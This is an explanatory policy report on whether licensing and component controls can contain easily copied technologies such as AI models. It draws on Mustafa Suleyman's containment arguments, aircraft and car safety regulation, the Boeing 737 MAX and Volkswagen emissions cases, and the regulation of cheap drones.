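# Can licensing and component controls contain technologies that are cheap to copy?

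## What does it mean to contain a technology, and what tools are used?

Containing a technology means keeping it within limits that a society has set. Governments have tried to do this with aircraft, cars, dangerous chemicals and biological materials by requiring permits, restricting parts and ingredients, and closing certain routes. Part of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is whether the same methods would work for it. Unlike an aircraft, a finished AI model is a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

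Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has done much to bring the word "containment" into this debate. In September 2023, he was heading the start-up Inflection AI, launching *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, and urging governments to license powerful AI systems. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he cited today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft as a technology that "an extremely strict licensing regime" had successfully contained. That month he also dismissed the fear that governments cannot regulate AI. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We'll apply the same frameworks that have been successful previously."

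His own writing is more doubtful. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) writes that regulation is essential but not enough. To the argument that societies can manage AI as they have managed cars, planes and medicines, he replies, "If only it were that simple." He explains that regulators prepare for what they can anticipate. Rules do not stop determined bad actors or accidents, and they leave the financial rewards for pressing ahead unchanged. They also do not solve the problem that each state wants both to restrain the technology and to own it.

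The aviation remark and the doubt about precedents look inconsistent, but both can be right if they concern different things. Licensing is a plausible reason why flying is safe, but it does not follow that licensing could keep a technology rare, or keep it from someone who has no interest in holding a licence. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs found the same tension in the book as a whole. Their review, *AI's Wave* in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the argument from a first chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible" to a late one called "Containment Must Be Possible", and judges many of the proposals at the end naive.

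People still compare AI with ordinary products. *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained that cartons of milk and washing machines face stricter rules than AI does. In September 2026, Suleyman told CNBC that the products people trust have all been through standards bodies and that AI is next, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. That may be a fair point about product safety, but AI, unlike a carton of milk, can be copied in large numbers overnight.

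### Three aims

In Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023), Suleyman defined containment broadly, saying that people should always be able to slow or completely stop a technology at any stage of its development or use. This definition describes a power that a society might hold but doesn't specify what the society wants to do with that power, and there are at least three possibilities.

One aim is safe use, meaning that the technology does little harm even if a huge number of people have it. Safe use is naturally measured by harm per flight, mile or dose, so a regime can do well on it even if the technology spreads without limit. For example, if deaths per mile halve while total miles driven double, car regulation has succeeded at safe use, although the number of road deaths stays the same.

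Scarcity is a different goal, which is that few people should have the technology at all. It is measured by how many holders there are and who they are. Suleyman has this goal in mind when he asks whether anyone can prevent mass proliferation or keep bad actors from acquiring a technology. Confino also quotes him suggesting, apparently with the same goal in mind, that letting an AI system rewrite its own code might need a licence, "just like for handling anthrax or nuclear materials". If one holder in a thousand can cause a catastrophe with such a technology, the careful conduct of the other 999 does not make up for it.

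The third aim is to delay the spread of a technology that will eventually spread anyway. The delay is measured by the containment window, the time between a capability's first appearance and its acquisition by those a control is meant to exclude. The third of the ten steps in Suleyman's book is to slow AI down, perhaps with export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad. Issues in Science and Technology quotes him as saying that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable." But a two-year delay helps much only if defenders use the time, for example to repair the systems an attacker would hit.

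A safety record is therefore evidence about safe use, but not much evidence about the other two aims. Aircraft are a strong precedent for making AI products work reliably, but a much weaker one for keeping a dangerous model away from criminals.

Containment also has a narrower meaning in engineering. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Suleyman used the word for the ability to set boundaries on an AI system and restrict what it can do, as distinct from alignment, which means getting the system to act on human values. Containment in that sense concerns one system and its operator, while containing a technology involves everyone who might build or run such a system. The two overlap if every operator has to contain its own systems, and in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman writes that every commercial lab,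 start-up and government would have to keep containing and aligning self-improving systems indefinitely. An operator who declines to do so is a problem for law and policing, however good the engineering is elsewhere.

### Three tools

Licensing requires people, firms or products to have official permission before they can act or be sold. For example, drivers must pass a test to get a driving licence, and a court can later take it away. Someone without a licence can still start a car, but licensing works because police check, unlicensed drivers face penalties, and most people want to keep the right to drive.

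Component control restricts the parts, ingredients or equipment that a technology needs. For example, some high-security locks take a key that a shop can cut only from a special blank, and the lock's maker supplies those blanks only to approved dealers. Any locksmith may know how to cut the key, but can't do it without the blank. The control has to cover only a handful of suppliers, rather than the far larger number of people who might want a key. Its weakness is substitution, which means switching to another part, supplier or method that nobody controls. A locksmith who can mill a blank from plain brass, for instance, doesn't need one from the lock's maker.

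A route restriction limits where something may travel or which channels a supplier may use to deliver it. A legal petrol tanker with a qualified driver, for example, may still be banned from a road tunnel. Closed airspace and online services that block connections from certain countries work the same way. The authority has to monitor the route, and the restriction is less effective if there is a convenient way around it.

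Each of these tools can serve more than one aim. A driving licence is meant to make driving safe, while a permit to hold anthrax is meant to keep anthrax scarce, though the paperwork may look much alike. Proposals to license AI vary in the same way. Some would require developers to get permission to build a system, while others involve only testing before release. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, wants such testing to start as a voluntary scheme and expects it to become mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*.

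Suleyman's 2023 case drew on all three tools. He wanted licences for powerful systems. He thought the reasoning behind export controls on China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. He also told Axios that human control would remain possible because AI depends on chips and fibre-optic cables, and because the internet is "quite a well-policed environment" even for a model that anyone can download. The point about chips is stronger than the one about policing, since a chip is an object that a government can count. Confino gives the example of laws against drug sales and the promotion of terrorism online, which have not eliminated either. Reducing the volume of most online offences is still worthwhile, but partially blocking a model file mostly delays access, because a person needs to obtain the file only once.

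### Fixed cost, marginal cost and copying

The fixed cost of a product is the cost of making the first unit, including research, design, the factory, and failed attempts. The marginal cost is the cost of making one more. If F is the fixed cost and c is the marginal cost, n units cost F + nc in total, or F/n + c each.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose an aircraft maker spends $10 billion on a new design and $50 million to build each aircraft. After a thousand aircraft, the average cost is $60 million, but the next one still costs $50 million. Now suppose a software firm spends $100 million on a program and $1 to deliver each copy. After a million copies, the average cost is $101, but the next copy still costs $1.

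Control depends on how much an outsider must spend to get a unit without the maker's consent, and hardly at all on the average cost. Someone who steals the aircraft's drawings still needs about $50 million per aircraft, plus a factory, engines and skilled workers, and a government has many chances to notice or refuse these. Someone who obtains the program spends only a dollar. The $100 million that the first maker spent is no barrier, because a copier does not have to spend it again.

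A computer copies a file by reading its sequence of ones and zeros and writing the same sequence somewhere else. This leaves the original intact and produces an identical copy, which can itself be copied. An owner can detect stolen petrol by checking how much is left in the tank, but cannot detect the theft of a copied file that way. A government that seizes one copy cannot tell from it how many others exist.

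The key file in an AI system contains the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Computing power costs money, so a copied model that is cheap to possess may still be expensive to run on a large scale.

A capability can also spread without copying, when another developer trains a new model that does the same things. The relevant cost is then the fixed cost, which may fall. Suleyman's warning to Marketplace was mainly about this. He said that only about 20 organisations could train very powerful models in 2023, but that 200 million people might be able to within a decade because compute was getting exponentially cheaper. Measured AI prices can test this forecast only if we know which of these costs they track. A control that stops copying can still fail if training a new model becomes cheap, and controls on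 training don't stop people from copying a model file that has already leaked.

Suleyman treats nuclear technology as an exception to the historical rule that technologies get cheaper and spread. He points out that it is very expensive and complicated to produce and involves dangerous radioactive materials, and that governments have monitored enrichment facilities and licensed access to the relevant knowledge. Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, requires specialised plants, and there are few of them. Instruments can detect radiation, though shielding can hide it. Taking material from a store also reduces what is left, which inspectors can check by weighing it. AI resembles nuclear technology only in its advanced chips, which require specialised machines, materials and knowledge concentrated in few hands. Suleyman thinks this concentration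 helps containment in the near term. The model weights produced with those chips have none of the features that make nuclear material easier to contain.

### Five questions for every case

Suleyman's essay closes with nine questions about a technology: whether it has many uses or one, whether it is moving from atoms to bits, how fast its price and complexity are falling, whether safe alternatives exist, whether a small attacker can do outsize damage with it, whether it acts autonomously, whether it gives states a strategic edge, whether it favours attack or defence, and whether resources or engineering constrain it. The list covers both how dangerous a technology is and how hard it is to police. This report uses a separate test for its cases, with five questions that deal only with enforcement. The test overlaps with his list on physical inputs and cost.

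1. How many makers are there? Inspectors can visit five factories. They cannot visit five million garages. The number also matters for self-restraint. At the end of November 2026 Suleyman said of AI that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports, and a rule like that holds only if every capable maker accepts it.

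2. Is there a scarce physical input? If so, a component control has something to act on, provided that no substitute is at hand. Substitutes can work in either direction. Suleyman notes that governments could ban CFCs, a family of refrigerants, partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. A good alternative makes it easier to abolish a product and harder to ration an ingredient.

3. Can a violation be seen, and does anyone see it in time? Catching offenders after the event may be enough to deter small, frequent harms. It is a poor answer to a rare and very large one.

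4. Do users gain from staying legal? Airlines did, on Suleyman's account: without safety rules passengers would never have trusted them, and business would have suffered. A person who wants a technology in order to hurt people has no customers to reassure.

5. What does one more copy cost? If each unit is expensive, every new one gives the authorities another chance to step in. If a copy costs next to nothing, the control has to work before the first leak, because a single leaked copy can supply everyone who has the means to run it.

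## How did licensing make aircraft and cars safe?

Suleyman's example of a contained technology was the airliner, which does well on all five questions. Airbus and Boeing build most large airliners. Each plane costs tens of millions of dollars, needs an airport, and shows up on radar, and the airlines that buy them need passengers to trust them. Cars are harder to contain because there are hundreds of millions of them and their owners keep them at home. Both are far safer per trip or per mile than they used to be, but it isn't obvious how much of the improvement came from licensing.

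### One airliner, many permissions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner in stages, according to an article on Mondaq by the law firm Holland & Knight. The first stage is the type certificate, which covers the design. The maker and the FAA settle which standards apply, and the maker must then show that the design meets them, for example that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.

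A good design can still be built badly, so a manufacturer needs a production certificate, which allows it to build aircraft to the approved design under continuing FAA oversight. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The design included four bolts to hold the panel in place, but workers had left them out. The FAA then capped Boeing's output of 737s at 38 a month.

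Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design. The certificate stays valid only while the airline keeps up the maintenance.

Spare parts need approval too, and they come with a release certificate that a mechanic checks before fitting them. This component control is unusual because it keeps bad parts out of aircraft without restricting who may buy approved ones. It depends on genuine certificates. In 2023 the industry discovered that a small London dealer, AOG Technics, had sold thousands of engine parts with forged documents, and airlines had to take engines out of service to remove the parts.

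The US also licenses the people who fly and repair aircraft. An airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying, a separate qualification for the type of aircraft, and a medical examination every six or twelve months. Congress extended the 1,500-hour requirement to co-pilots after a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, although both of its pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. Mechanics can lose their licences for signing off bad work.

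Finally, the crew needs permission for each flight. Air traffic control issues a clearance with a route and an altitude, and in the United States every aircraft flying between 18,000 and 60,000 feet must have this clearance. Governments can also close airspace. On 11 September 2001 the FAA ordered all civil aircraft over the country to land, and controllers guided more than 4,000 down safely within a few hours.

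This worked because nearly every pilot wanted to comply. Closing airspace does not physically stop anyone, and in 1994 a man crashed a stolen Cessna on the White House lawn, inside prohibited airspace. Governments also sometimes draw the boundary in the wrong place. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet when a missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight 17 at 33,000 feet, killing all 298 people on board.

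### The safety record in the air

In 2024, MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated passengers' risk of dying in an accident or attack on a commercial flight. Worldwide, the risk per boarding fell by a factor of almost 40, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The improvement has continued in recent years. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counts one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. In 2025 it recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, eight of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for its member states, defines accidents differently. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports 85 accidents on scheduled flights in 2025,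 four of them fatal, with 387 deaths. The accident rate was 2.2 per million departures, down from 2.6 the year before.

Deaths rose in 2025 on both counts, but a single year is weak evidence of a trend. Two crashes, in India and Washington, caused over 77% of the deaths in IATA's total.

Certificates alone cannot explain the safety record, because they do not work equally well everywhere. African airlines averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, compared with 0.18 for North Asian airlines. Both groups fly under certificates from governments that have signed up to ICAO's standards. African airlines' accidents often involve turboprops, which have a worse record than jets worldwide, but the gap is still very wide for jets alone, at 5.37 against 0.14. Differences in enforcement probably explain part of the gap. States average only 69% in ICAO's audits of how well they oversee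 aviation, and the worst weaknesses include too few qualified staff and too little inspection.

Private oversight may matter too. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines, although airlines that can pass the audit were probably safer to begin with.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement.

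The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. An early version could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time and needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate. Boeing later extended MCAS to low-speed flight, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let a single sensor trigger it. If that sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS would push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

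The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS, and they agreed to leave it out of the manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the new aircraft seem as much like the old one as possible, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, even though it had estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 more people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world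 had done so.

Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could, and accident rates had fallen for decades while the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, so blaming delegation as such would be too simple. But the arrangement left the FAA relying on Boeing to say which changes mattered, when Boeing stood to lose money by identifying one. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

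Licensing did let regulators take the Boeing 737 MAX out of service. Fewer than 400 were flying, regulators knew who operated each one, and within days of the second crash none was carrying passengers. The United States kept them grounded for 20 months.

### The cost of slow approval

Electric air taxis are small battery-powered aircraft that take off vertically. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Troy Nehls, who chairs the House aviation subcommittee, complained that none had a type certificate yet. Joby Aviation, one of the leading developers, had agreed on initial standards with the FAA in 2020, and the FAA then changed its approach to the category in 2022.

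The usual first step, settling which standards apply, works only if suitable standards exist. For a new kind of aircraft, the FAA decides what counts as safe through a series of "issue papers", and manufacturers told the hearing that this process was opaque. According to Mondaq, a bill that a Senate committee approved in July 2026 would require the FAA to publish expected timelines and a plan for improving the issue papers.

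We can't measure how much harm the delay has done, because nobody knows how safe or useful these aircraft would have been. But the harm is real, and it falls mainly on newcomers, since an established company can sell its certified models while it waits. The bill would also have the FAA issue guidance on delegating more of this work. That may well speed up the process, but delegation is also where oversight of the MAX failed.

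### Drivers, cars and dangerous loads

The US system for cars is much looser. States license drivers after a test and register each vehicle to an owner, so the police can trace a number plate and the maker can send recall notices. Car designs need no type certificate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards for parts such as brakes, seat belts and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance, according to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. The agency tests some cars after they go on sale and can order a recall. Europe requires approval before sale.

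The best evidence that driver licensing itself saves lives comes from graduated licences, which US states began to adopt in 1996. A teenager first drives under supervision, then alone but with limits on night driving or young passengers, and finally without restrictions. Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall compared states in 2011 and found that stronger programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. One possible reason for the increase is that some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with less practice. In 2024, drivers aged 15 to 20 were still 9% of the drivers in fatal crashes but only 5.2% of licence holders, according to NHTSA.

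Many people also drive without a valid licence. NHTSA found that they made up 13% of the drivers in fatal crashes in 2012. Heavy Duty Trucking (2000) reported an earlier study by the AAA Foundation, a research charity, which found that they were involved in 20% of fatal crashes in 1993–1997. That figure is higher partly because one crash can involve several drivers, and partly because the study included drivers whose licence status was unknown. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2026) found that 82% of the unlicensed drivers in its state's fatal crashes also had no valid liability insurance. Drivers who ignore the licensing rules therefore often ignore the insurance rules too, and the threat of losing a licence can do little to deter those who have already lost theirs.

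Trucks that carry hazardous cargo are subject to further controls. In the United States the driver needs a special endorsement, which involves a security check, and the truck must carry placards that identify the type of hazard. States can designate the roads such trucks must use or avoid. In 1982 a petrol tanker fire in California's Caldecott Tunnel killed seven people, and the state now allows such loads through only between 3 and 5 in the morning. European countries sort tunnels into five classes, from those open to all dangerous goods to those closed to nearly all of them.

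These rules move the risk to places and times where a fire would kill fewer people. They do not reduce the amount of petrol on the roads, and a detour may add miles. Enforcement is fairly easy because tankers are large and most hauliers want to stay in business, though a driver who removes the placards looks much like any other trucker.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet safety standards, but they need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a model's emissions before they can sell it. Volkswagen's diesel cars went through this advance approval.

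The official test took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from this pattern and from other signs, such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during the test and cut them back on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on the road with portable instruments in the boot, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They published the results in 2014.

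Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and offered a software update, but California's regulators found that the update did not fix them. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until they had an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted the cheating. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, including close to 600,000 in the United States.

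Volkswagen's cars passed the emissions test but broke the rule, because the rule limited pollution on real roads and the test covered only a sample of driving that the company could predict. Market pressure did not help either, because the cars drove well and nitrogen oxides, unlike bad brakes, mostly harm people other than the buyer. An outside test that Volkswagen's engineers had not planned for, and then a regulator who could withhold the next permission, eventually exposed the scheme.

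### A century of road deaths

These rows come from *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) series on US road deaths that goes back to 1900.

| Year | Registered vehicles (millions) | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 9.2 | 48 | 12,155 | 25.54 |
| 1940 | 32.5 | 302 | 32,914 | 10.89 |
| 1967 | 96.9 | 964 | 51,559 | 5.35 |
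| 1972 | 118.8 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2000 | 221.5 | 2,747 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 260.4 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 297.5 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Deaths per mile driven fell by 95% between 1920 and 2024, but the number of vehicles grew about 32-fold and the distance driven 69-fold, so annual deaths more than tripled. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, the second-lowest rate on record.

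The death rate on the roads fell by 79% between 1920 and 1967 and by 78% between 1967 and 2024. It was therefore falling at least as fast before the first federal vehicle standards took effect in 1968 as after, so the standards can't explain the whole decline. Better roads, tyres, brakes and hospitals must explain much of the earlier fall. Driver licensing may also have contributed, though states adopted it slowly, and South Dakota did not require a driving test until 1959.

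However, the decline in road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles had stalled by the early 1960s. The rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, the year Congress passed the law behind the standards, then fell to 2.76 by 1982. Some of that drop came from the oil crisis and the national 55 mph speed limit, but the timing fits the view that the standards restarted progress.

Looking at individual devices is a more careful way to divide the credit. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, a study for NHTSA, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) combined the measured effectiveness of each safety technology with crash data for every year from 1968 to 2019. They estimate that the technologies saved over 860,000 lives, and attribute 552,174 (64%) to the federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. In its announcement, NHTSA credits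 the standards with all 860,000, well above the study's figure.

Even the 64% is uncertain. The rule deserves more credit if manufacturers fitted a device early because they expected a rule, as they may have, and less if they might eventually have fitted it everywhere anyway. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in 12.5% of new cars in 2004 and 20.2% in 2007. A federal standard made it universal for 2012 models. It would probably have kept spreading without the standard, but it's hard to believe every cheap car would have had it by 2012.

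Seat belts make it even harder to tell how much of the safety gain came from vehicle standards. An earlier NHTSA analysis credited them with 329,715 of the 613,501 lives that safety technologies saved between 1960 and 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Yet fewer than 15% of people wore them in 1983, long after the standards had put them in every new car. By 2007, over 80% did, as Simons and colleagues note. State laws requiring people to wear them, starting with New York's in 1984, surely contributed a lot to the increase.

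Estimates of the combined effect of these policies vary enormously. Jensen reported a calculation by Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, that federal and state measures of every kind, including drink-driving enforcement, prevented 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015. This implies that without them, hundreds of thousands of Americans would have died on the roads each year. Drivers, carmakers and insurers would probably have reacted long before deaths reached that level, so the device-by-device estimate is safer to use.

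Insurers acted on their own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurance companies fund, says it began crash-testing cars in 1995 to push designs beyond the federal minimum. The courts mattered too. In *Larsen v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court held in 1968 that a carmaker has a duty to design a car that is reasonably safe in a crash. The first federal standards took effect the same year, so no before-and-after comparison can fully separate the effects of liability and regulation.

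Aviation has the same problem. In the late 1960s the engineer Don Bateman developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. After a TWA jet hit a hill in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people, the FAA ordered airlines to install the device in every large airliner. I doubt anyone can say how many of the lives saved were due to the invention and how many to the order.

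### More machines, safer machines

Safety regulation therefore did much to make cars and aircraft safer, although licensing in the strict sense contributed less than people usually assume. That record supports aviation-style approval as a way to make AI products reliable, but not as a way to keep them scarce. Nobody designed these systems to limit the number of cars and aircraft, which grew enormously under them. The FAA did cap Boeing's output, but only to make the company fix its factory. If anything, safety rules helped the technologies spread, because more people will fly if they expect to arrive safely.

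The licences also test whether people can operate the machine competently, not whether they intend harm. All four hijackers who flew the aircraft on 11 September 2001 held US pilot certificates. The man who drove into a crowd in Nice in 2016 and killed 86 people had rented the truck he used. Governments have since locked cockpit doors, vetted foreign flight students and put barriers around public squares, which the ordinary licensing system did not do.

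These licensing systems also did not have to stop people from making their own copies. Airliners are scarce mainly because they are expensive, and aviation regulators could count on cost to keep aircraft scarce until small drones became cheap.

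## What happened to aviation rules when drones became cheap?

A new Cessna 172, a four-seat plane in which many pilots learn to fly, costs more than $400,000. The small drones that the United States imported from China in 2025 had an average declared value of $1,446, and those from Taiwan $784, according to the FAA (2026). Hobbyists can also build drones at home. The FAA regulates both planes and drones in the same airspace, so drones are a good test of how much aviation's rules relied on aircraft being expensive.

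The FAA's estimates for 2025 add up to about 2.9 million drones in the United States. The country has a little over 200,000 private and business aircraft with pilots on board, and several thousand airliners.

| Type of drone | Weight | US fleet in 2025 | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | under 250 g | 885,000 | None for hobby flying |
| Small, hobby | 250 g to 25 kg | 1.55 million | One per owner |
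| Small, commercial and public | 250 g to 25 kg | 424,516 | One per drone |
| Large | over 25 kg | over 8,000 | One per drone |

The FAA's estimates of the number of hobby drones range from 410,000 to 1.93 million, because one registration can cover any number of drones and hobbyists do not report their flights. The FAA's *Forecast Overview (2026–2046)* (2026) gives 1.1 million commercial drones, but that total includes lapsed registrations. The FAA can only estimate how many drones there are, whereas regulators knew who operated each 737 MAX when they grounded the aircraft.

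### A number plate that broadcasts

An ordinary drone needs no type certificate, and its pilot needs much less training than an airline pilot. Hobbyists take a short online safety test. People who fly for work must pass a written exam to get a remote pilot certificate. Over 90% of those who take the exam pass, and the FAA had issued more than 493,000 certificates by December 2025. Like other pilot licences, the certificate doesn't show how its holder intends to use the aircraft.

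A registration number on the side of a drone is too small to read from the ground, so the FAA requires drones to broadcast a signal called Remote ID over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which a nearby phone or other receiver can pick up. The signal gives an identifying number and the drone's position, height and speed. It also gives the operator's location if the manufacturer built Remote ID in, or the takeoff location if the drone uses an add-on module. The FAA at first wanted drones to report over mobile networks as well, which would have made tracking possible from a distance, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule in 2021. Full enforcement began in March 2024. Hobby drones under 250 g are exempt from both Remote ID and registration.

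A drone's Remote ID signal does not include the owner's name, which the FAA keeps in its registration database. According to *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a police officer who picked up a signal had to ask one of 25 FAA agents nationwide to look up the owner. Those agents also worked on drug smuggling, and they typically replied within 48 hours. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this said the delay would slow their response, and the state and local forces knew little about Remote ID.

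The system has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up registrations, and in March it showed local police how to use the data. But the Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app for police by August 2025, and GAO still lists the related recommendation as open.

Enforcement was also weak before Remote ID. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) reported that some police did not know what information to give the FAA about unsafe flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found widespread violations of altitude limits, difficulty identifying operators, and no central system for tracking drone activity, according to Flying's *DOT’s Office of Inspector General Critical of FAA’s Drone Oversight*.

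The FAA has also issued few penalties. In February, the FAA (2026) announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025, and action in 2025 against eight certificate holders. One operator had flown near aircraft fighting a wildfire, and another close to the Super Bowl. The FAA now requires legal action when a drone flight endangers the public, breaks airspace restrictions or helps someone commit another crime, and the maximum fine is $75,000 per violation. These penalties may deter a photographer with a business to protect, but only if someone can identify the photographer.

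### The end of DJI's no-fly zones

Geofencing is software that compares a drone's satellite position with a map and keeps the drone out of set areas. It can prevent mistakes even by pilots who have never heard of the rules. DJI, the Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker, introduced it voluntarily in 2013. Iain Gray, an aerospace professor at Cranfield University, said in evidence for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Domestic Threat of Drones* (2019) that safeguards like geofencing can stop "inadvertent" users but not "malicious" ones.

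On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its US no-fly zones with warnings (DJI, 2025). The app still alerts pilots near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires but no longer stops them from flying there, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas*. DJI had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier.

The company had some good reasons for the change. Its maps did not always match the FAA's. A fire service could get instant approval from the FAA to fly near an airport and then have to wait for DJI staff to unlock the drone. DJI also pointed out that regulators had never required geofencing in the decade since it began, and said there was no evidence that risk had increased after the change in Europe. It gave no figures to support the claim about Europe. Counts of drone sightings can't show whether risk increased because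 of the change, since the pilot and the drone's software are rarely identified.

Four days before the American change, a man launched a drone from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the Palisades wildfire. He lost sight of it, and it hit a firefighting aircraft and made a hole in its wing, grounding the aircraft for repairs. Investigators traced him, and he pleaded guilty. Geofencing is meant to stop careless users like him, but the old system was still in force and did not prevent the collision.

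DJI probably should have kept the geofence for ordinary hobbyists instead of replacing it with a warning, even if emergency services needed a faster way through. The change also shows how fragile a voluntary control can be, because DJI could protect a large share of the airspace with one software update and remove that protection with another, without a regulator's approval.

### Disruption at airports

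Khan (2026), in *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?*, cites FAA records of 601 drone sightings near US airports between April and June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter. Better flying weather may explain some of that rise, and a reported sighting doesn't confirm that a drone was there. In June, a JetBlue pilot approaching New York reported a possible collision at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

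From 226 reports in 2025, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) identified 116 significant disruptions at 25 German airports. They estimated the direct cost at €60 million or more, and the total at up to €160 million including the knock-on effects of delays and cancellations, according to cash.ch's *Störungen durch Drohnen kosten deutsche Luftfahrt zig Millionen* (2026). Air traffic control counted 166 drone sightings at Germany's 15 international airports in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier, according to *Mehr Drohnensichtungen an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026).

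Part of this increase may come from better detection. Fakti.bg's *Number of drone sightings at German airports has risen significantly* (2026) reports that Berlin's airport had 28 sightings in those six months, up from eight in all of 2025, and that air traffic control thinks a new police detection system is the reason. Only seven of the 28 stopped traffic. *2026 schon 145 unerlaubte Drohneneinflüge* (2026) reports a separate air traffic control count of 145 cases nationwide in which drones hindered flights. Judging by Berlin, many of those were probably minor.

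A few incidents were serious. In October 2025, drones over Munich on two consecutive days led to 81 cancelled flights and affected about 10,000 passengers. The authorities never found out who launched them or why, according to The Insider's *Disruptions from unidentified drones cost German aviation industry close to €160 million*. In September 2026, suspected drones at Luxembourg's airport forced 17 Luxair flights to divert and affected more than 1,800 passengers, according to Cumhuriyet's *Havalimanında dron şüphesi*. At the end of October, reported drones near Jersey's airport disrupted seven flights. Rumble and Sullivan, in *Rogue Drones Ground Flights and Trigger a Military Response*, add that nine medical procedures were cancelled and that officials had named no suspect by 2 November. On 19 November, Genoa's airport closed for four hours after controllers saw two drones, according to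 Report's *Unidentified drones prompt closure of Genoa airport* (2026).

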